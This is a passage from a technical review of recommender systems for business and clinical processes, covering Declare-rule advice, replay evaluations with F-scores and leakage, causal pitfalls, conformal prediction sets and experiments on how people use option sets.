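Donadello and colleagues apply the method to 782 sepsis cases from a Dutch hospital, with the aim of avoiding admission to intensive care. They take this outcome from *Outcome-Oriented Predictive Process Monitoring* (2017), a benchmark that classifies the cases by whether the patient was eventually admitted.

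For simplicity, the example uses only templates for single activities. Of the 24 activities in the log, 12 appear in at least 5% of cases. These produce 48 rules, and the software keeps 24 of them. The software trains the tree on 625 cases, of which 540 avoided intensive care.

| Path through the tree | Cases | Avoided intensive care |
|---|---|---|
| Release A happens | 460 | 460 |
| No Release A, no admission to a ward | 56 | 0 |
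| No Release A, admission to a ward, exactly one Release B | 37 | 37 |
| As above but not exactly one Release B, and exactly one white-cell test | 21 | 7 |
| As above but not exactly one Release B, and not exactly one white-cell test | 51 | 36 |

Release A and Release B are two types of hospital discharge. Release A is more common, but the published data do not show the reasons for either.

Most patients avoided intensive care on three of these paths, which end in Release A, a single Release B, and some number of white-cell tests other than one. Donadello and colleagues give advice for two unfinished cases. A patient 15 steps into treatment has had three white-cell tests and two ward admissions, and staff have just recorded Release B. Another patient is only five steps in and has had triage, fluids and antibiotics. The weights are 0.4 for fit, 0.4 for purity and 0.2 for frequency, which gives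 these scores:

| Path | Purity | Frequency | Fit at 15 steps | Score at 15 steps | Fit at 5 steps | Score at 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release A | 1 | 85.2% | 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.5 | **0.77** |
| One Release B | 1 | 6.9% | 1 | **0.81** | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| White-cell tests | 0.126 | 6.7% | 0.875 | 0.41 | 0.875 | 0.41 |

For the patient at five steps, the software selects the Release A path because so many good cases followed it. It recommends only that Release A should happen. This leaves the doctor free to choose every treatment but gives little help in choosing one. A normal discharge is more likely to be a sign of recovery than a cause of it.

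The software gives two recommendations for the patient at 15 steps. The one it ranks as more important is that Release A should not happen. The other is that "exactly one Release B" should not be violated, so staff should not record Release B again.

The advice against Release A is hard to justify. None of the 460 training patients with Release A went to intensive care, compared with 85 of the 165 without it. The advice appears only because the winning path is on the "no Release A" side of the tree. The software turns every condition on the path into an instruction, even those that only describe which cases were left at that point. It puts this instruction first because Release A is at the top of the tree.

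A single extra event can also reverse the advice. If staff record Release B a second time, "exactly one Release B" is permanently violated, so the fit of that path falls to 0.67 and its score to 0.68. The Release A path then has the highest score, 0.77, and the software advises that Release A should happen.

A case that breaks a rule can no longer match that rule's path in full, but the patient may be fine, and the software can still recommend a different path. The phrase "the case cannot be recovered" is therefore too strong. If a path with a broken rule still has the highest score, the algorithm skips that rule and gives advice about the others. The resulting list doesn't show that one of the conditions can no longer be met.

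"It should become violated" is confusing in a different way. For a patient on the white-cell path who has had one test, the recommendation would be that "exactly one white-cell test" should become violated, which means the doctor should order another test. Donadello and colleagues recognise that users may not know Declare, and suggest translating the recommendations into ordinary sentences.

### Rules that conflict

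Donadello and colleagues check each rule separately, which can miss conflicts between rules. De Giacomo and colleagues show how this happens in a ticket office where a customer who pays must eventually collect a ticket, and nobody may both collect a ticket and cancel. Suppose a customer pays and then cancels. The customer could still satisfy the payment rule by collecting the ticket, and has not yet broken the cancellation rule, but can no longer satisfy both.

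If the winning path included both rules, Donadello and colleagues' software would recommend satisfying the payment rule and not violating the cancellation rule, but the customer can't do both. The software accepts a path only if at least three training cases followed it, so its rules must be compatible when a case starts. They may no longer be compatible by the time someone asks for advice.

De Giacomo and colleagues detect such conflicts by also monitoring all the rules together as one large rule. The designer can then specify which rule takes priority. If the cancellation rule takes priority in the ticket office, a customer who has paid and cancelled does not collect the ticket.

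They also allow a rule to apply only while another is in a certain state. This would fix the amoxicillin problem if staff record both the start and the end of each course. The rule "the end of the course must follow the start" is possibly violated while the course lasts, so the software could forbid anaesthesia only during that time.

### Counting the choices that remain

Donadello and colleagues say that the way their system is built makes its recommendations flexible. Whether a rule leaves more freedom than a next step depends on the rule.

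Suppose there are three activities, a, b and c, and four steps left. With no advice, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible continuations. "Do b next" fixes one step and leaves 3³ = 27. "Do b eventually" rules out only the 2⁴ = 16 continuations without any b, so it leaves 65. The rule "Never do c" leaves just two activities at each step, or 2⁴ = 16 continuations, so by this count it is more restrictive than naming the next step.

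Rules such as response also depend on what has already happened, for example whether a has just happened for the first time and b has not happened yet.

| Advice | Continuations left |
|---|---|
| No advice | 81 |
| b must happen at some point | 65 |
| Response: b must follow every a | 40 |
| Do b next | 27 |
| Alternate response: b must follow every a before a happens again | 21 |
| Never do c | 16 |
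| Chain response: b must come directly after every a | 12 |

Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues order Declare's templates by strictness in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP* (2024). Any case that satisfies chain response also satisfies alternate response, and any case that satisfies alternate response also satisfies response. "Do b next" falls in the middle of this order. Chain response is stricter because it fixes the next step and also applies to every later a. One of Donadello and colleagues' sepsis examples is a chain response, in which a white-cell test should come immediately after antibiotics. Once a nurse has given the antibiotics, this rule specifies the next step as firmly as any next-step recommendation.

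The comparison also depends on how long the advice lasts. If the software names the next step each time and the user always follows it, only one of the 81 continuations remains. "Do b eventually" leaves all three activities open at first, but a user who puts off b for three steps must do it at the fourth.

These counts weight every continuation equally, though continuations are rarely equally valuable. Being able to do two blood tests in either order adds to the total but probably matters little to a doctor, while being able to postpone surgery might matter a great deal.

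A designer can make a loose rule stricter by adding a deadline. *Supporting Autonomous Process Execution within a Multi-Perspective Constraint Frame via Numeric Planning* (Wittlinger, Acitelli and colleagues, 2026) does this for hip fractures. Surgery must take place within 36 hours of the patient's assessment, unless the patient's temperature is above 37 degrees, for example because of a chest infection. A rule that required surgery only "eventually" would permit a pointless week of delay. Another rule requires that patients who weigh at least 100 kilograms receive at least 100 micrograms of anaesthetic at least two hours before surgery.

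Wittlinger and colleagues' software uses the rules to produce a complete sequence of steps. It assigns a penalty for breaking each rule, then searches for a way to finish the case that keeps both the total penalty and the time low. A doctor who sees only that sequence is again getting next-step recommendations, even if the rules would allow many other sequences.

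## Replays of past cases: how well rule recommendations match good outcomes

Donadello and colleagues tested their rules on eight public event logs, which cover hospital treatment, hospital billing, loans, building permits, traffic fines and manufacturing. Some logs record several outcomes, and the building permits come from five municipalities, so there were 22 tasks in total. The rules matched the outcomes very closely on 18 of them, and they conclude that flexibility does not make recommendations less reliable.

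### How the replay works

For each task, the researchers sorted the cases by start date. They used the earliest 80% to build the recommender (about 70% to train the decision tree and 10% to choose settings) and the latest 20% to test it. The order matters because a real recommender can learn only from earlier cases.

For each test case, the software gave advice after every event, up to a limit of 40 or fewer. Each piece of advice was then compared with the finished case.

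A finished case can count as following the recommendations without matching every rule in the chosen path. Its fit is the share of those rules that it matches, and it counts as following if its fit reaches a set threshold. The threshold is 0.55, 0.65, 0.75 or 0.85, whichever worked best on the cases set aside for choosing settings. A case that matches two of three rules has a fit of 0.67, which is enough at the two lower thresholds. Donadello and colleagues argue that counting partial matches is realistic, since managers skip recommendations they don't need.

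The fit also includes rules the case had already satisfied before the advice, so a case can count as following the advice even if nobody did anything differently afterwards.

| | Case ended well | Case ended badly |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the advice | True positive | False positive |
| Did not follow it | False negative | True negative |

Precision is the share of followers that ended well, and recall is the share of good endings that came from followers. The F-score combines the two:

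F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose 50 of 100 cases ended well, and 45 cases followed the advice, of which 40 ended well. Precision is 40/45, or 89%, recall is 40/50, or 80%, and the F-score is 84%.

This measure penalises some of the freedom the rules are supposed to allow. In the sepsis example, the software advised Release A for a patient five steps into treatment. If that patient instead went home with Release B and never needed intensive care, the replay would record a false negative.

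### Scores on the 22 tasks

The table gives the best score that any family of rules achieved on each task. The last column gives a baseline, which is roughly the score that useless advice would get if every case counted as following it. The baseline is 2p/(1 + p), where p is the published share of cases that ended well.

| Log and outcome | Tasks | Best F-score | If every case "followed" |
|---|---|---|---|
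| Gynaecology treatment | 4 | 98–100% | 37–88% |
| Loans, 2012 | 3 | 100% | 29–65% |
| Building permits | 5 | 99.8–100% | 28–47% |
| Loans, 2017 | 3 | 100% | 21–64% |
| Traffic fines: paid in full | 1 | 96% | 63% |
| Billing: never closed | 1 | 95% | 18% |
| Sepsis: type of discharge | 1 | 94% | 92% |
| Sepsis: intensive care | 1 | 75% | 25% |
| Billing: reopened | 1 | 74% | 10% |
| Manufacturing: rejected work orders | 1 | 60% | 69% |
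| Sepsis: return within 28 days | 1 | 20% | 25% |

Some of these results look different when compared with the yardstick. The 94% for type of discharge is barely above what useless advice would score, because 86% of cases count as good. The 74% for reopened bills is among the four weakest scores, but only 5% of bills were reopened, so the rules must have captured a real pattern. The rules did worse than the yardstick on manufacturing and on returns to the emergency room.

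Donadello and colleagues attribute the scores on reopened bills and returning patients to the data. Good and bad cases went through very similar sequences of activities, so rules about sequence could not distinguish them. The decision trees did badly even on the cases they were trained on. Donadello and colleagues propose adding other recorded facts, such as a patient's age or test results, which the software ignores. In manufacturing, the tree was eight levels deep with many paths, which made it harder to find one that suited an unfinished case.

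The intensive-care result of 75% is difficult to interpret because the paper is inconsistent about which outcome is good. In its worked example, the good outcome is avoiding intensive care, which 86% of patients achieve, but the dataset statistics list 14% of cases as good. If the common outcome is the good one, 75% is a poor score, since useless advice would score about 92%. If the rare outcome is the good one, 75% is a strong score, but the advice would steer patients towards intensive care.

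In these tests, "good" is sometimes only a label and doesn't mean that anyone would want the outcome. The two loan logs each provide three tasks, one each for accepted, cancelled and refused applications. In the 2012 log, the shares of good cases in the three tasks are 48%, 35% and 17%. These add up to 100%, so each task counts a different outcome as good, and in one of them that outcome is a refused loan. The test measures how well rules separate one outcome from the others.

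### Requiring and forbidding

Donadello and colleagues also compared five families of rules. The first only counts single activities, for example "a happens exactly once". Three others each add one type of rule to the first: choices between two activities, positive relations such as "b must follow a", or negative relations such as "b cannot follow a". The fifth uses all of these rules.

Positive relations did best overall. For reopened bills, they scored 74%, while negative relations scored 40%. The paper's explanation is that ruling out one activity gives little guidance on what should happen instead. A Friedman test, which compares the families' rankings across the 22 tasks, gave a p-value of 0.0007, so differences this large would be very unlikely if all the families were equally good.

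The evidence that requiring beats forbidding is weaker than this p-value suggests. In the follow-up test, which compares families in pairs, the paper reports that positive relations were significantly better than single-activity rules and choices, but not that they were significantly better than negative relations. Average ranks calculated from the published scores are 2.1 for positive relations and 3.3 for negative relations. That gap of 1.2 is just short of the roughly 1.3 needed for significance with 22 tasks. Negative relations also had the best score on the manufacturing, traffic fines and type of discharge tasks.

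"b must happen at some point" leaves more freedom than "b must follow a", and the family limited to the looser kind of rule scored lower. Looser advice may be less reliable, or a tree may just do better when it has more kinds of rule to choose from.

### Outcomes that are themselves rules

Some of the near-perfect scores follow from how the paper defines its outcomes. In the building-permit tasks, the outcome is whether the case obeys the rule that the office must eventually retrieve missing data after it sends a confirmation of receipt. This rule fits the response template, one of the templates the software uses to generate its own rules. A tree that tests only this rule would sort every case correctly. Positive relations, which include the response template, scored 100% on four of the five municipalities and 99.8% on the other.

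Rules about single activities also scored above 99% on all five. This is not very surprising, because whether the office ever retrieved missing data largely determines whether it did so after the confirmation. One gynaecology task has an outcome of the same form, and positive relations scored 98% on it.

Donadello and colleagues recognised a related problem in the other three gynaecology tasks, where a particular test or examination settles the outcome as soon as it happens. They cut each of those cases off just before that point. They did not cut the permit cases, because the outcome of a response rule isn't known until the case closes. That is a good reason to think the unfinished case doesn't reveal the outcome, but the replay compares the advice with the finished case, which does reveal it.

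The three gynaecology tasks still reached 100% after the cuts. The rules may reflect a real pattern, or the cuts may have created one. Cases containing the telltale test now stop in the middle of treatment, so a rule such as "b must follow a" may fail only because the cut removed b.

The loan tasks may have a similar flaw. *Learning to act* (Branchi, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2022) uses the same 2012 loan log to recommend next steps, and its description shows that the log records a customer's acceptance of an offer as an activity. The rule "Offer accepted must happen" would then predict accepted loans perfectly but be useless advice to a loan officer. Donadello and colleagues do not mention removing such activities from the loan logs, and their version of the 2012 log has 36 event types, the same number as in Branchi and colleagues' version. For traffic fines, Donadello and colleagues'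 log has 10 event types and Branchi and colleagues' has 11, so Donadello and colleagues may have removed one. The rules scored 96% on that task, not 100%.

Predictions made before a case ends are much less accurate. In *Compliance-Aware Predictive Process Monitoring*, De Santis, Park and colleagues (2026) trained ten models to predict outcomes from unfinished cases in four of the same logs.

| Outcome | Best rule advice, checked against finished cases | Predictions from unfinished cases |
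|---|---|---|
| Loan accepted, 2012 | 100% | 52–63% |
| Loan accepted, 2017 | 100% | 62–75% |
| Fine paid in full | 96% | 75–80% |
| Intensive care | 75% | 67–92% |

The gap on loans suggests that much of the 100% comes from using information from the end of each case. The comparison is only indicative, though, because De Santis and colleagues deliberately added cases that comply with certain business rules to their test set. It is also reasonable to judge advice on finished cases, since people can follow it only after they receive it.

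### Following advice and causing the outcome

Even when a rule doesn't restate the outcome, following it may not cause that outcome. For example, one rule recommends Release A, a normal discharge, which is probably a sign of recovery rather than a cause of it. Sending a very sick patient home to satisfy the rule would probably do harm. No replay could reveal this, because the log contains few or no patients whom doctors discharged for that reason.

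Doctors tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, so a treatment that saves lives may be more common among patients who die. A rule learned from records of these cases would recommend against the treatment.

Kubrak and colleagues point out in *Prescriptive process monitoring* that advice based on a predictive model may miss the cause of a bad outcome when the model relies on correlation. Only a few of the 36 papers in that version of the review took causes into account when deciding whether to intervene. The objection applies as much to next-step recommendations as to rules, and tests of next-step systems show how large the resulting error can be.

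### Next steps for job seekers

De Leoni, Dees and Reulink built a recommender for a Dutch company that helps people who have lost their jobs (*Design and Evaluation of a Process-aware Recommender System based on Prescriptive Analytics*). The company's staff choose among services such as training, workshops and face-to-face meetings. The software looks up which activities have followed similar histories, predicts the chance of finding work after each one, and recommends the activity with the highest chance. It can also offer the top few as an option set, but the test used a single recommendation.

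The researchers randomly set aside 3,074 of 12,296 past cases for testing and cut each one off at a random point. For each test case, they found a group of similar cases and compared those where the recommended activity came next with those where a different one did. On average, 74% of customers found a job in time when the next activity matched the recommendation, and 63% when it did not.

The difference was statistically significant in favour of the advice in 39% of the test cases, with an average gain of 20 percentage points, and against it in 4%, with an average loss of 8 points. The remaining 56% or so showed no clear difference. Nearly all the significant gains came from advice given in the first four months, although the average case lasted about a year.

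Comparing similar cases is better than comparing all followers with everyone else, but the groups can be matched only on what the company recorded. The log also includes steps customers took themselves to look for work. If the recommended activity is one of these, the customers who did it may have been more motivated. Even when the activity is a workshop, staff may have offered it to people who seemed likely to benefit.

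De Leoni and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They wanted a live test in which only some customers would get recommendations, but the company refused because of the possible effect on its business. They had reason to want one, because two of them had worked on the unsuccessful live test that Kubrak and colleagues cite.

### One policy, two estimates

Branchi and colleagues tested the same next-step advice in two ways. They modelled the loan and traffic-fine logs as Markov decision processes, in which the bank or the police choose actions and customers or drivers respond with probabilities estimated from the log. They then used reinforcement learning to find the policy with the highest value. For the bank, value meant interest earned minus the cost of staff time. The police earned three credits for a fine paid in full within six months, two within a year and one after that, and lost credit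 if a driver won an appeal.

One test used a second model, built from held-out cases, to simulate 100,000 cases under the recommended policy and then under customary practice (the most frequent action in each state). The other test, a replay, compared held-out cases that followed the policy from the start with those that did not. These are the results when 60% of the cases were used for training.

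| | Loan offers accepted | Fines paid in full |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, customary practice | 38.9% | 41.7% |
| Simulation, recommended policy | 53.7% | 42.3% |
| Replay, advice not followed | 9.4% | 9.9% |
| Replay, advice followed | 34.4% | 90.9% |
| All held-out cases | 16.1% | 40.5% |

For traffic fines, the replay shows a difference of 81 percentage points and the simulation a gain of 0.6. This is probably because drivers partly determine whether a case "follows" the policy. If a driver pays at once, the police have few decisions left and hardly any chance to depart from the policy. Otherwise, they have to add a penalty and eventually send the fine for collection, and they could depart from the policy at each step. Sending the fine early, which was the main advice, may help a little but is very unlikely to raise payment from 10% to 91%.

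The simulation is more believable for fines than for loans. Under customary practice, which means always taking the most common action, 41.7% of simulated fines are paid, close to the 40.5% in the held-out cases. For loans, 38.9% of simulated offers are accepted, more than twice the real 16.1%. The bank's staff evidently act quite differently from the simulated customary practice, so the simulated gain of 15 points is not a gain over what they really do.

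The loan policy also shows that results depend heavily on how a good outcome is defined. It recommends that the bank accept more applications, make more offers and call customers afterwards. The value it maximises includes interest and staff time but not losses from unpaid loans. A bank that followed these recommendations might well score higher on this measure but lose money.

### Recommending the whole remainder of a case

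Some recent systems recommend every remaining step in a case. *Complete Suffix Prediction for Recommendation via Latent Retrieval over Process Graphs* (Madad, Bertrand and colleagues, 2026) does this for purchase orders. A neural network finds the 15 past continuations that best suit an unfinished case, and the software recommends the shortest. The orders actually took 1,111 hours on average, compared with 437 for the recommended versions. The system found a recommendation for 72% of cases.

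The estimated saving of 674 hours holds only if a new case would take as long as the old one it copies. This is doubtful because the old case was picked as the shortest of 15. Suppose the continuations differ only by luck, and each is equally likely to take any time between 0 and 2,000 hours. The average is 1,000 hours, but the shortest of 15 takes 125 on average. The software would report a saving of 875 hours, although copying that case would save no time on average.

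Better sequences of steps may explain some of the real difference, but luck probably explains a good deal of it, because the system's estimate of the duration is off by 428 hours on average even when it only predicts the most likely continuation. Madad and colleagues also did not split the cases by date, so the system could copy continuations from cases that started later than the one it was advising on. They leave temporal-logic rules and causal methods to future work.

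*Efficient Distance Pruning for Process Suffix Comparison in Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2026) also starts from past continuations, but infers the best next action by comparing ones that ended differently. It speeds up the search by skipping many of the comparisons without changing the result, so it gives no stronger evidence that the actions caused the outcomes.

### Comparing rules with next steps

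None of these papers tests rules and next steps on the same cases, so the claim that flexibility does not reduce reliability has no direct support. Donadello and colleagues say a numerical comparison is impossible because other systems produce a different type of recommendation. But they treat next-step advice as a special case of their rules, so they could have restricted the software to chain responses and run the same replay, much as they did for the other families of rules.

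Both groups studied traffic fines, so their results can be roughly compared. The next-step policy has an F-score of about 88%, based on figures in Branchi and colleagues, while the rules scored between 93% and 96%. The rules look slightly better, but the two papers define following differently. A case had to match the whole next-step policy from its first activity, whereas it could count as following the rules even after breaking one of them. The next-step policy also raised payments by only 0.6 percentage points in simulation despite its 88% F-score, so a difference of a few points is poor evidence that one kind of advice helps more than the other.

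A better comparison requires knowing what would have happened under actions that nobody took. *SimBank* (De Moor, Weytjens and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan process and can generate the true outcome of each test case under every intervention. *ProCause* (2025) describes a way to estimate the missing outcomes for real logs, taking account of the order and timing of events. In tests on a simulator with known outcomes, combining several models gave the most accurate estimates on average.

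Either tool could in principle compare recommending a rule with recommending a next step. The next step is easier to simulate because it specifies the action. A rule such as "surgery must eventually follow diagnosis" permits many courses of action, some much better than others, so the result depends on how the simulated doctor chooses among them. Past logs are a poor guide to how a doctor would choose, because the doctors in them had never seen the rule.

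## Controlled experiments: people with restricted, optional and free choice

Experiments can show how people use advice, because researchers decide who sees it and already know the right answers. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) tested option sets in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. They paid 2,751 people online to identify the objects in distorted photographs. The experiment used 1,200 photographs and 16 possible answers, such as bear, bicycle and oven, and participants gave 194,407 answers. Without help, people were right 76.0% of the time. An image classifier, a program that gives each possible answer a confidence score, was right 84.8% of the time.

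The researchers' software used the classifier's scores to make a list of likely answers for each photograph. Some participants saw a strict list, while others saw a lenient one with an "Other" option that let them give any of the remaining answers. The lenient version still encouraged people to choose from the list.

### How to make a list with a known error rate

The software made these lists with conformal prediction, a method that lets the designer choose what share of lists may leave out the right answer. This share is the error rate, α. The share of lists that contain the right answer, 1 − α, is called the coverage.

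The software then needs some photographs with known answers, called the calibration set. Here there were 120. For each one, it calculates

score = 1 − the classifier's confidence in the right answer,

so a high score means that the classifier gave the right answer little credit. With m calibration photographs, the software sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes number (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold. For a new photograph, it lists every answer for which 1 minus the classifier's confidence is no higher than the threshold.

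With 120 photographs and an error rate of 10%, the threshold is the 109th score. If that score is 0.95, the list contains every answer to which the classifier gives at least 5% confidence. For a photograph that the classifier rates 60% dog, 30% cat and 6% bear, the list is dog, cat and bear. For one that it rates 97% car, the list contains only car.

The method works because a new photograph from the same source is equally likely to rank anywhere among the calibration photographs. Its score therefore has about a 90% chance (109 in 121) of being no higher than the threshold. This holds even if the classifier's confidence scores are inaccurate, although a poor classifier will produce longer lists.

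Coverage is an average over many photographs. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that researchers sometimes mistake it for a statement about an individual case. Lists with 90% coverage overall might contain the right answer for nearly all photographs of cars but for far fewer photographs of bears.

Coverage is also a much weaker guarantee than a worst-case one. Someone who always picked the worst answer from a conformal list could be wrong almost every time, because most lists with more than one answer contain a wrong one.

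The designer still has to choose the error rate. A low rate produces long lists, which make the choice harder, while a high rate produces short lists that more often lack the right answer. Someone restricted to a list without the right answer cannot answer correctly. In the experiment, when the list contained the right answer, people did better with shorter lists, except on easy photographs.

A calibration set of 120 photographs allows 120 different thresholds, and testing each one separately would take many participants. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez shortened the search by assuming that someone who picks the right answer from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. This let them use one response in place of responses to many other lists. Nobody can check the assumption directly, because a person who has already seen a photograph with one list can't respond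 to it afresh with another. To see how much the assumption mattered, the researchers scrambled the responses so that they often violated it. Even when they scrambled the responses for every photograph, the threshold they found gave an accuracy only 3.8% below the best.

### Why people did better with strict lists

Strict lists led to higher accuracy than lenient lists at every error rate that gave competitive results. This was despite people with strict lists getting every photograph wrong when the right answer was missing from the list, while people with lenient lists could still choose it. Strict lists must therefore have led to higher accuracy on photographs where the right answer was on the list, by enough to outweigh those errors.

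Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain the result by noting that, with lenient lists, people found the right answer when it was missing from the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right one was listed. But the second count includes people who picked a wrong answer from the list, which a strict list also allows, so it exaggerates the harm done by choosing outside the list. The difference in accuracy between strict and lenient lists is better evidence that people lost more right answers than they gained by doing so.

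How well people must use their freedom depends on the coverage, c. Let r be the share of missing answers that people find when they can leave the list. Let s be the share of listed answers that they would get right with a strict list but get wrong with a lenient one. The lenient list is better only if

(1 − c) × r > c × s.

The more reliable the list, the better people have to be at recognising when to leave it. If the list contains the right answer in 95% of cases, the lenient version is better only when r, the share of missing answers people find, is more than 19 times s, the share of the other answers they spoil. If people find half of the missing answers, the lenient list is worse as soon as they spoil more than about 2.6% of the others. With 80% coverage, they could spoil up to 12.5%.

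Some of the benefit of strict lists does not depend on people's judgement, because when the classifier puts only one answer on the list, the participant can only confirm it.

De Toni, Okati and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets*, estimate how much a strict list could help. They used the same kind of photographs, equally distorted, but simulated the participants from the mistakes real people made without help. The simulated person was right 77.1% of the time alone and 91.9% with the best strict conformal lists, while the classifier was right 85.7% of the time. Real people may choose from the lists differently.

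### Who loses from a strict list

Average accuracy can rise even when a strict list makes some people worse off. Suppose 76 of 100 people would identify a photograph correctly without help. If they had to choose from a strict list, 18 of the other 24 might get it right, but 4 of the 76 might get it wrong because their list left out the right answer. The total would still rise to 90.

Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) call this counterfactual harm in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*. Their method lets a designer limit how often it happens. Using responses from two experiments with people, they found a trade-off between accuracy and harm, so keeping harm low may mean accepting lower average accuracy.

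The most accurate list can be one that few doctors would accept. This example is adapted from an abstract one by De Toni and colleagues. A patient has one of three conditions: A (40% probability), B (35%) or C (25%). The doctor can't recognise A, so if the patient has it, she picks one of the three at random. If the patient has B or C, she is right 60% of the time and otherwise mistakes it for A.

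With all three conditions on a strict list, she is right 49% of the time. If the software removes A, she always recognises B and C, so she is right 60% of the time. This is the best list, but it leaves out A, the most likely condition, so every patient who has A gets the wrong diagnosis. Conformal prediction would never produce this list, because it adds answers in order of the classifier's confidence.

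De Toni and colleagues prove that finding the best list is computationally hard in general. They propose a faster method that accounts for which answers a person tends to confuse. In the simulation with distorted photographs, the method raised accuracy from 91.9% to 92.5%.

### Optional lists compared with no list

Strict lists worked better than lenient ones in the photograph experiment, but a lenient list may still be better than no list. Cresswell, Sui and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial with three tasks (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). Participants named an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, chose the emotion in an online comment, or decided what type of thing a name in a sentence referred to. They could always choose any answer.

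Each task had three groups of 50 people. One group had no help, another saw the model's top three answers, and the third saw a conformal list. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, and the researchers told participants the coverage level.

| Task | Model's accuracy alone | Lists with the right answer | Average length | Answers people took from the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 83.3% | 94.1% | 1.68 | 95% |
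| Emotions | 67.2% | 91.8% | 2.49 | 92% |
| Names | 91.1% | 98.2% | 1.82 | 99% |

People with conformal lists were more accurate than people without help on all three tasks, by 0.8 to 1 standard deviation. They also did better than people who always saw three answers, by 0.4 to 0.7 standard deviations. The lists did not consistently make people faster.

A conformal list is short when the model is confident, so users can judge from its length how difficult the case is. In this trial, the lists helped most when they contained a single answer, which amounts to a next-step recommendation that the user can refuse. In a follow-up test on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues made the lists slightly longer, with 2.77 answers on average, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%.

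People chose answers outside the lists 8% of the time, about as often as the lists were wrong, which suggests that they took the stated coverage seriously. But going outside a list helps only when the list is wrong, and the adoption figures do not show whether people did so in those cases.

In the emotions task, leaving the list can explain only a small part of the errors. People were wrong in 41% of responses and left the list in 8%. In at most another 8% of responses, they stayed on a list that didn't include the right answer. In at least a quarter of all responses, then, the list included the right answer and people chose a different one from it. Forcing everyone to stay on the list could have raised accuracy by at most 8 percentage points if they otherwise chose as before.

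The model alone still beat people with lists on emotions and names. People beat the model on objects even without help. But for some types of object that the model recognised poorly, such as bandages and batteries, poor lists tended to make people less accurate than they were without help.

### What to do with a list

Hullman and colleagues argue that the best way to use a conformal list is "underdefined". The list doesn't show which of its answers is more likely, so people have to decide that for themselves. Hullman and colleagues describe research in which some participants made up their own minds first and then checked whether their answer was on the list. Others started with the list and considered only the answers on it.

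Suppose a doctor looks at a photograph of a patient's skin. Before seeing any advice, she thinks the chance of eczema is 50%, psoriasis 40% and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, 10%. The software then shows her a list with 90% coverage that contains psoriasis and melanoma. Two of the strategies Hullman and colleagues formalise would change her beliefs as follows.

| Use of the list | Eczema | Psoriasis | Melanoma |
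|---|---|---|---|
| No list | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Give the list 90% in total and keep her own proportions within it | 10% | 72% | 18% |
| Treat the listed conditions as equally likely and rule out the rest | 0% | 50% | 50% |

A third strategy is to ignore the probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst case. A doctor using it would refer the patient for a cancer test. Three doctors could therefore act differently on the same list, and there would be no basis in the list for calling any of them wrong.

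An accurate probability for each condition would be more informative, at least for a doctor who has no information the model lacks. She could weigh the harm of missing a melanoma against the drawbacks of an unnecessary test. But accurate probabilities are hard to produce when there are many possible answers, which is part of the appeal of conformal lists. Hullman and colleagues also cite a proof that such lists are the best form of advice for someone who wants to make the worst outcome as good as possible. A cautious doctor may want that, but a bank with thousands of small loans probably cares more about the average outcome.

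### The wildfire game

Photographs need only one decision each, whereas *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested strict option sets on a series of decisions. Its 1,600 participants, again paid online, played 16,000 rounds of a game in which a fire spreads across a forest of 100 squares. At each step, the player puts out the fire on one burning square. Every other burning square may set fire to its neighbours, and squares with more trees catch fire more easily. A burning square left alone burns out after three steps. The score is the number of squares that never burn.

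An AI agent, which had learned the game over 150,000 practice rounds, gives each burning square a value. The software rescales these values so that the best square has 1 and the worst has 0. A square stays in the option set if

rescaled value + a small random boost ≥ 1 − width.

The designer sets the width to a number from 0 to 1. At 0, the player can usually do only what the AI would do. At 1, the player can choose any burning square. The software fades out the squares the player can't select.

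The loss that a given width allows depends on the range of values at that moment. Suppose the best square is worth 10 and the worst is worth 0. A width of 0.1 then permits squares worth at least 9, ignoring the boost. If the worst square is worth 9.8, the same width permits only squares worth at least 9.98, even though any choice would be nearly as good. The designer tries different widths with real players and keeps the one that works best, but no width guarantees a particular result.

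To do this efficiently, Straitouri and colleagues divide the range of widths in two, test the middle of each half over several rounds, drop any half that is clearly worse, then divide what remains and repeat. The random boost, usually below 0.02, makes this possible by ensuring that a slight change in width only slightly changes how often each option set appears. Results at one width are therefore informative about nearby widths. The search still needs a lot of data, which in practice would mean a great many patients. One demonstration had a budget of 30,000 simulated rounds, with results drawn from the experiment.

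The best results came from widths of about 0.08 to 0.12. Players with these option sets did 29.65% better than players with a free choice and 2.31% better than the AI alone. The percentages compare total squares lost to fire, with slightly less weight on later losses. For every 100 squares that unaided players lost, the AI alone lost about 72 and players with option sets lost about 70.

Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from the AI. Simply following it would have saved 28 of those 100 squares, and leaving players some choice saved fewer than 2 more, or about 6% of the total gain by this calculation. That share may be slightly too high, because the researchers picked the best width from the same rounds they used to measure the gain.

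Although the AI was much better than the players, they improved slightly on its choices when they could pick only among its top-ranked moves. A narrow option set prevents the serious mistakes a player can make with a free choice, because the player can only swap one good move for another. The experiment had no lenient version that let players choose outside the set, so it does not show what they would have done if allowed to.

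Designers can expect the best width to do at least about as well as the AI or the person alone, since the range of widths includes both following the AI and choosing freely. But they need enough trials to find it. The software used one width throughout each round, and a designer might do better with a narrow set when the AI is reliable and a wider one when it is not.

### Hints and tips that people can ignore

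Milani Fard and Pineau tested a lenient set in their web-navigation experiment. Participants had to visit as many pages as possible containing a target word, such as "marriage", on a version of Wikipedia for schools. They could click any word on a page. The software searched for that word together with a keyword from the page and opened one of the top eight results at random. Each participant had ten attempts.

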